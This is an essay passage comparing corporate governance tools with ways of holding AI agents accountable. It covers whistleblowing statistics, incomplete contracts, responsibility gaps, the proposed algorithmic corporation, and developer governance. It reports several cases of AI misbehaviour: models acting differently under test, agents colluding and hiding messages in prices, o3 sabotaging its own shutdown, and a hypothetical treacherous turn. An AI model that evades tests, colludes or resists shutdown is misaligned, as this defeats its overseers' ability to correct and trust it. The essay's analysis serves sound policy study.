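| Liability | Money that owners and managers want to keep | A budget that the system needs for its task, if it has one |
| Personal sanctions on directors | A director's fear of prison, disgrace or a ban from running companies | Retraining or withdrawal, which the system may not mind |
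| Disclosure and audit | Accounts, minutes and stock that outsiders can check against one another | Logs of what the system did, and tests of what it would do |
| Whistleblowing | An employee who knows what is going on and disapproves | Another AI system that watches it and can report to people |
| Competition law | Agreements and mergers between rivals | Messages and matching behaviour between agents |
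| Dissolution | The registration, assets and contracts that let the company operate | Its computers, its files and every copy of those files |

Liability probably carries over best to AI. An agent told to make a shop profitable should treat a likely fine as a cost, which can change its plans even if the fine doesn't upset it. But a company or an AI that treats fines only as costs will break the law whenever that is profitable. Personal sanctions help with this in companies, because a director who would risk the shareholders' money may be unwilling to risk prison. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, which is better than prison in one way, because it can change what the model tries to do. But retraining works less well as a threat, because it deters only a model that wants to keep its present goals, and such a model has a reason to hide what it did.

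Auditors catch misconduct at companies by comparing records that different people keep, such as a firm's invoices and its customers' payments. An AI system's logs can be much fuller than any company's minutes, but tests are less reliable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests, and researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. Inspectors of AI similarly need to see what systems do in ordinary use.

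The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The study doesn't show how many employees kept quiet, because it could count only frauds that somebody discovered. Employees had reason to keep quiet, since about four in five of the whistleblowers whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

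An AI system that reports another's misconduct doesn't risk its career as a human whistleblower does, but if it is a copy of the misbehaving model, it may not recognize the misconduct. In Shen and colleagues' AI consultancy, some agents did object, and the others stopped writing to them, so an AI whistleblower would need a way to reach someone outside the team. It would also have to be very accurate. If a system handled a million tasks a day and the AI monitoring it raised a false alarm about one in every thousand, regulators would get a thousand mistaken reports a day.

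Competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement. In the United States, rivals who keep prices high just by watching one another generally break no law, so AI agents could do the harm of a cartel without committing an offence. Pierucci and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents divided up markets or competed less without being told to, and they warn that agents could hide messages in prices or product descriptions. Breaking up a monopoly may not work on AI either. When a company is split, its halves get different owners and start to compete, but two copies of a model may still have the same goals.

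Dissolving a company mainly hurts bystanders. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, the firm's tens of thousands of employees had already left. The staff of a dissolved company usually look for other work, but an AI system might resist being shut down. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. And once someone outside the developer has a copy of a model's files, no court can be sure that every copy has been deleted.

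### Contracts that leave most things out

All these tools deal with versions of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to do something, but the agent has aims of her own and usually knows more about the work. The principal cannot simply trust her, and cannot watch everything she does. The 2020 paper *Learning from Learning Machines* reports a suggestion that this problem underlies everything from employment to democracy.

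Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, see the same problem in getting an AI to pursue what its designers want. In theory, the ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which would set out what the agent receives for every possible action in every possible situation, so that she would do exactly what the principal wanted by pursuing her own reward. Nobody can write such a contract, because nobody can foresee every situation or measure everything that matters. Designers who write a reward for an AI system have the same difficulty, and the system has no reason to protect whatever they leave out.

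Human contracts mostly work even though they leave out nearly everything. A bakery driver's contract may require only that she deliver the rolls by seven. If she finds an injured cyclist in the road, she stops, and she knows her employer can't reasonably object even though the contract doesn't mention cyclists. If they went to court, a judge would fill the gap with the law and what people ordinarily expect of drivers. The contract works because both sides know roughly how others would fill its gaps.

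Tightening the written part can make things worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only part of a job, a flat salary may work better than a bonus. Suppose a bank clerk divides eight hours between selling accounts and checking that customers want them, and the value of her day is the hours spent selling multiplied by the hours spent checking. If she earns a bonus for each sale, she spends all eight hours selling, and the value is 8 × 0 = 0. On a flat salary she has no reason to refuse an even split, which gives 4 × 4 = 16.

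Training has no exact equivalent of a flat salary, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same whatever it does. Developers can weaken the incentive by limiting how far training moves a model from its earlier behaviour, but the model then also learns less of what they wanted to teach it.

An AI therefore needs some substitute for the judge and the driver's common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI that connects a contract with the laws and norms around it, as people do. Language models have since made considerable progress towards this, and can usually describe what a decent driver would do. But the tobacco executives also knew what decent people would do, and didn't do it. The driver may stop both because she cares about the cyclist and because she would face her neighbours' disapproval and trouble with the police if she drove on.

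To supply that outside pressure, Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph" for groups of agents. It specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how people or other agents review the evidence. The aim is to make obeying the rules an agent's best choice, whatever its private goals. This would suit hotel-pricing agents, because a monitor can compare their prices. It would be less reliable against an agent much cleverer than its monitors, and Pierucci and colleagues note that more capable agents can learn to deceive weaker ones.

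### Harm with nobody to blame

In 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because the law then required them to show that a senior individual was personally guilty, and they could not. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when something goes badly and avoidably wrong but no person's share of the blame is in proportion to the harm.

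*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) argues that some organisations can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to that of their members, and that recognising this can close some of these gaps. This view would support both civil and criminal liability for companies. Britain moved in this direction in 2007 with a law that lets courts convict a company of manslaughter for how its senior managers organised its activities.

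In his 2021 paper, List extends the argument to AI. He is worried about systems that make important decisions in places their makers don't control, not about robotic floor cleaners or automatic trains in tunnels. Such systems can leave a gap in responsibility. For example, a hospital's AI might choose a fatal dose even though its engineers had tested it carefully and the doctor had followed the guidance. List's three conditions for responsibility, which concern moral judgement, information and control, apply to companies and machines alike. The hospital's AI may well have had the information and the control. Many systems can now also discuss right and wrong fluently, but it is harder to establish whether those judgements govern what they do.

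List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring moral agency is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It adds that an agreement can fill the gap in responsibility only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group that signs it responsible.

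That second objection is right about blame but matters less for compensation. A driver's insurer pays for a broken leg even though the insurer did nothing wrong. Insurance could protect a hospital's patients in the same way before anyone settles whether a machine can be a moral agent, but it can't provide someone who answers for the decision.

### A company for AI agents

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, think the law must first have a way to identify which AI did something. They imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

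Courts then need to identify the person behind the agent, so they can ask whether that person was careless. They also need to identify which AI systems share the same goals, so that a penalty affects the ones that chose to do harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this second task with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and Betty will carry on.

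Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that people own and AI systems run. It works as follows:

1. A person sets up the A-corp and enters it in a public register with the owner's name.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which lets it act for the A-corp.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One may only look at network settings, while another may spend up to $100.
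4. A bank or supplier checks each agent's permission against the register before dealing with it.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the chain of permissions back to the A-corp and its owner.

Any action taken with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's own, and the A-corp can't plead that a subordinate agent went beyond its job. A manager that needs money and computing power for its goals therefore has good reason to be careful about which agents it trusts. If it isn't, another agent may spend those assets on something else, or a court may take them. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt until most of the survivors act as single agents with stable goals. This is the kind of selection Alchian described, and it can be slow.

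They think the law should eventually require such registration for AI agents that act in public, because some people, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, don't choose which AI they deal with, and others, such as money launderers, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, by contrast, wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime. Delaware currently requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognise some organisations governed by software.

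The most serious difficulty is that an A-corp can lose only what it has. Suppose one with $50,000 can gain $20,000 from a fraud that costs its victims $1 million, with a one-in-ten chance of getting caught. If it had to pay for all the harm, the fraud would cost it $100,000 on average. But a court could take only the $70,000 it would then hold, so it would lose $7,000 on average and come out ahead. Confiscation deters the fraud only if the A-corp's original assets are greater than

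g · (1 − p) / p

where g is the gain and p is the chance of getting caught. Here that is $180,000, and the law could require A-corps to hold that much. If the chance of getting caught were one in a hundred, it would be nearly $2 million. Ordinary companies have the same problem, but their directors can also go to prison.

For an AI that expects to become too powerful for any court to punish, p is close to zero and no amount of capital is enough. AI researchers call it a treacherous turn when a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Arbel and colleagues reply that authorities could monitor A-corps as they grow and confiscate their assets in time, that A-corps would have less reason to rebel if they could get rich lawfully, and that other A-corps would help defend a system they profit from. These replies are strongest while no A-corp is much more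 capable than the rest.

Human ownership also weakens the incentives, because the owner can take all the profits as dividends and leave the AI manager with little to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that sensible owners might pay their AI managers by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals. That would make the AI more responsive to the law, but the owner would also be giving money to a system whose goals may differ from the owner's.

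### Leo XIV and the "faceless entity"

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV rejected legal personality for AI in a speech to researchers at the Vatican. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was there, reproduces its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). The Pope said machines are tools, which feel neither joy nor pain and do not know from within what responsibility means. He warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people "to confront a faceless entity".

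A lack of feeling does not by itself rule out legal personhood, since corporations are legal persons without feelings. The worry about responsibility is harder to answer. An A-corp has a named owner, unlike an anonymous agent. But Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default, and people who deal with an A-corp would not ordinarily see the owner's name. A victim could learn the name through the courts, then discover that the owner had done nothing wrong and the A-corp had no money left.

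Courts can already disregard limited liability when owners use a company to hide fraud or leave it with too little money, and Arbel and colleagues want them to do so readily with A-corps. They add that the law could abolish limited liability for A-corps if that proved necessary. An A-corp whose owner had to pay for all the harm it did would address much of the Pope's concern, though fewer people would want to own one.

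Both sides want traceable decisions and remedies for people who suffer harm. The Pope also called for independent oversight and effective international institutions. He said that perhaps the most urgent problem was the lack of institutions to put known principles into practice.

### The companies that build the AI

Until such institutions exist, much depends on the developers, which are companies under the same pressures as any other. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, most of which comes from investors and large technology firms that expect a return. A developer that held back a profitable model for safety could lose funding, computers and its best researchers to a rival. If this argument is right, developers will keep their internal safeguards only as long as the safeguards don't reduce profits much.

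Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested the argument. Its non-profit board, which had a legal duty to the organisation's mission and not to investors, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board had explained its decision badly, so it might have lost even without pressure from investors. But its formal power to dismiss him gave it little control when the staff could move to another company and computing power was available there.

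Defenders of special corporate structures answer that these help directors resist pressure for profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, so a shareholder would find it hard to sue them for spending money on safety. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, so the structure does more to permit caution than to enforce it. Anthropic also has a trust whose members hold no shares and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

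OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, controlled by a non-profit foundation that appoints its board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California did not oppose the change after OpenAI agreed to conditions, including that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. This seems a stronger protection than a trust alone, because officials outside the company can act if it violates the conditions.

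More recent evidence is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. That is very close to what the sceptics predicted. In the same month it refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. The refusal shows that the company doesn't base every decision on profit, but it came from executives, so it is weak evidence about whether the trust would have made them refuse.

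Laws can turn some of these voluntary promises into duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. According to Kolt, this law and New York's RAISE Act both refer to acts by models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. For the richest developers, the publicity may therefore matter more than the fine.

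Companies also help to write the rules that bind them. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, while OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Kolt expects AI agents to take a growing part in drafting, interpreting and enforcing law too. An AI regulator may have to do much of its checking with models rented from the companies it inspects, whereas New York State's inspectors don't depend on a garage for the equipment they use to check it.
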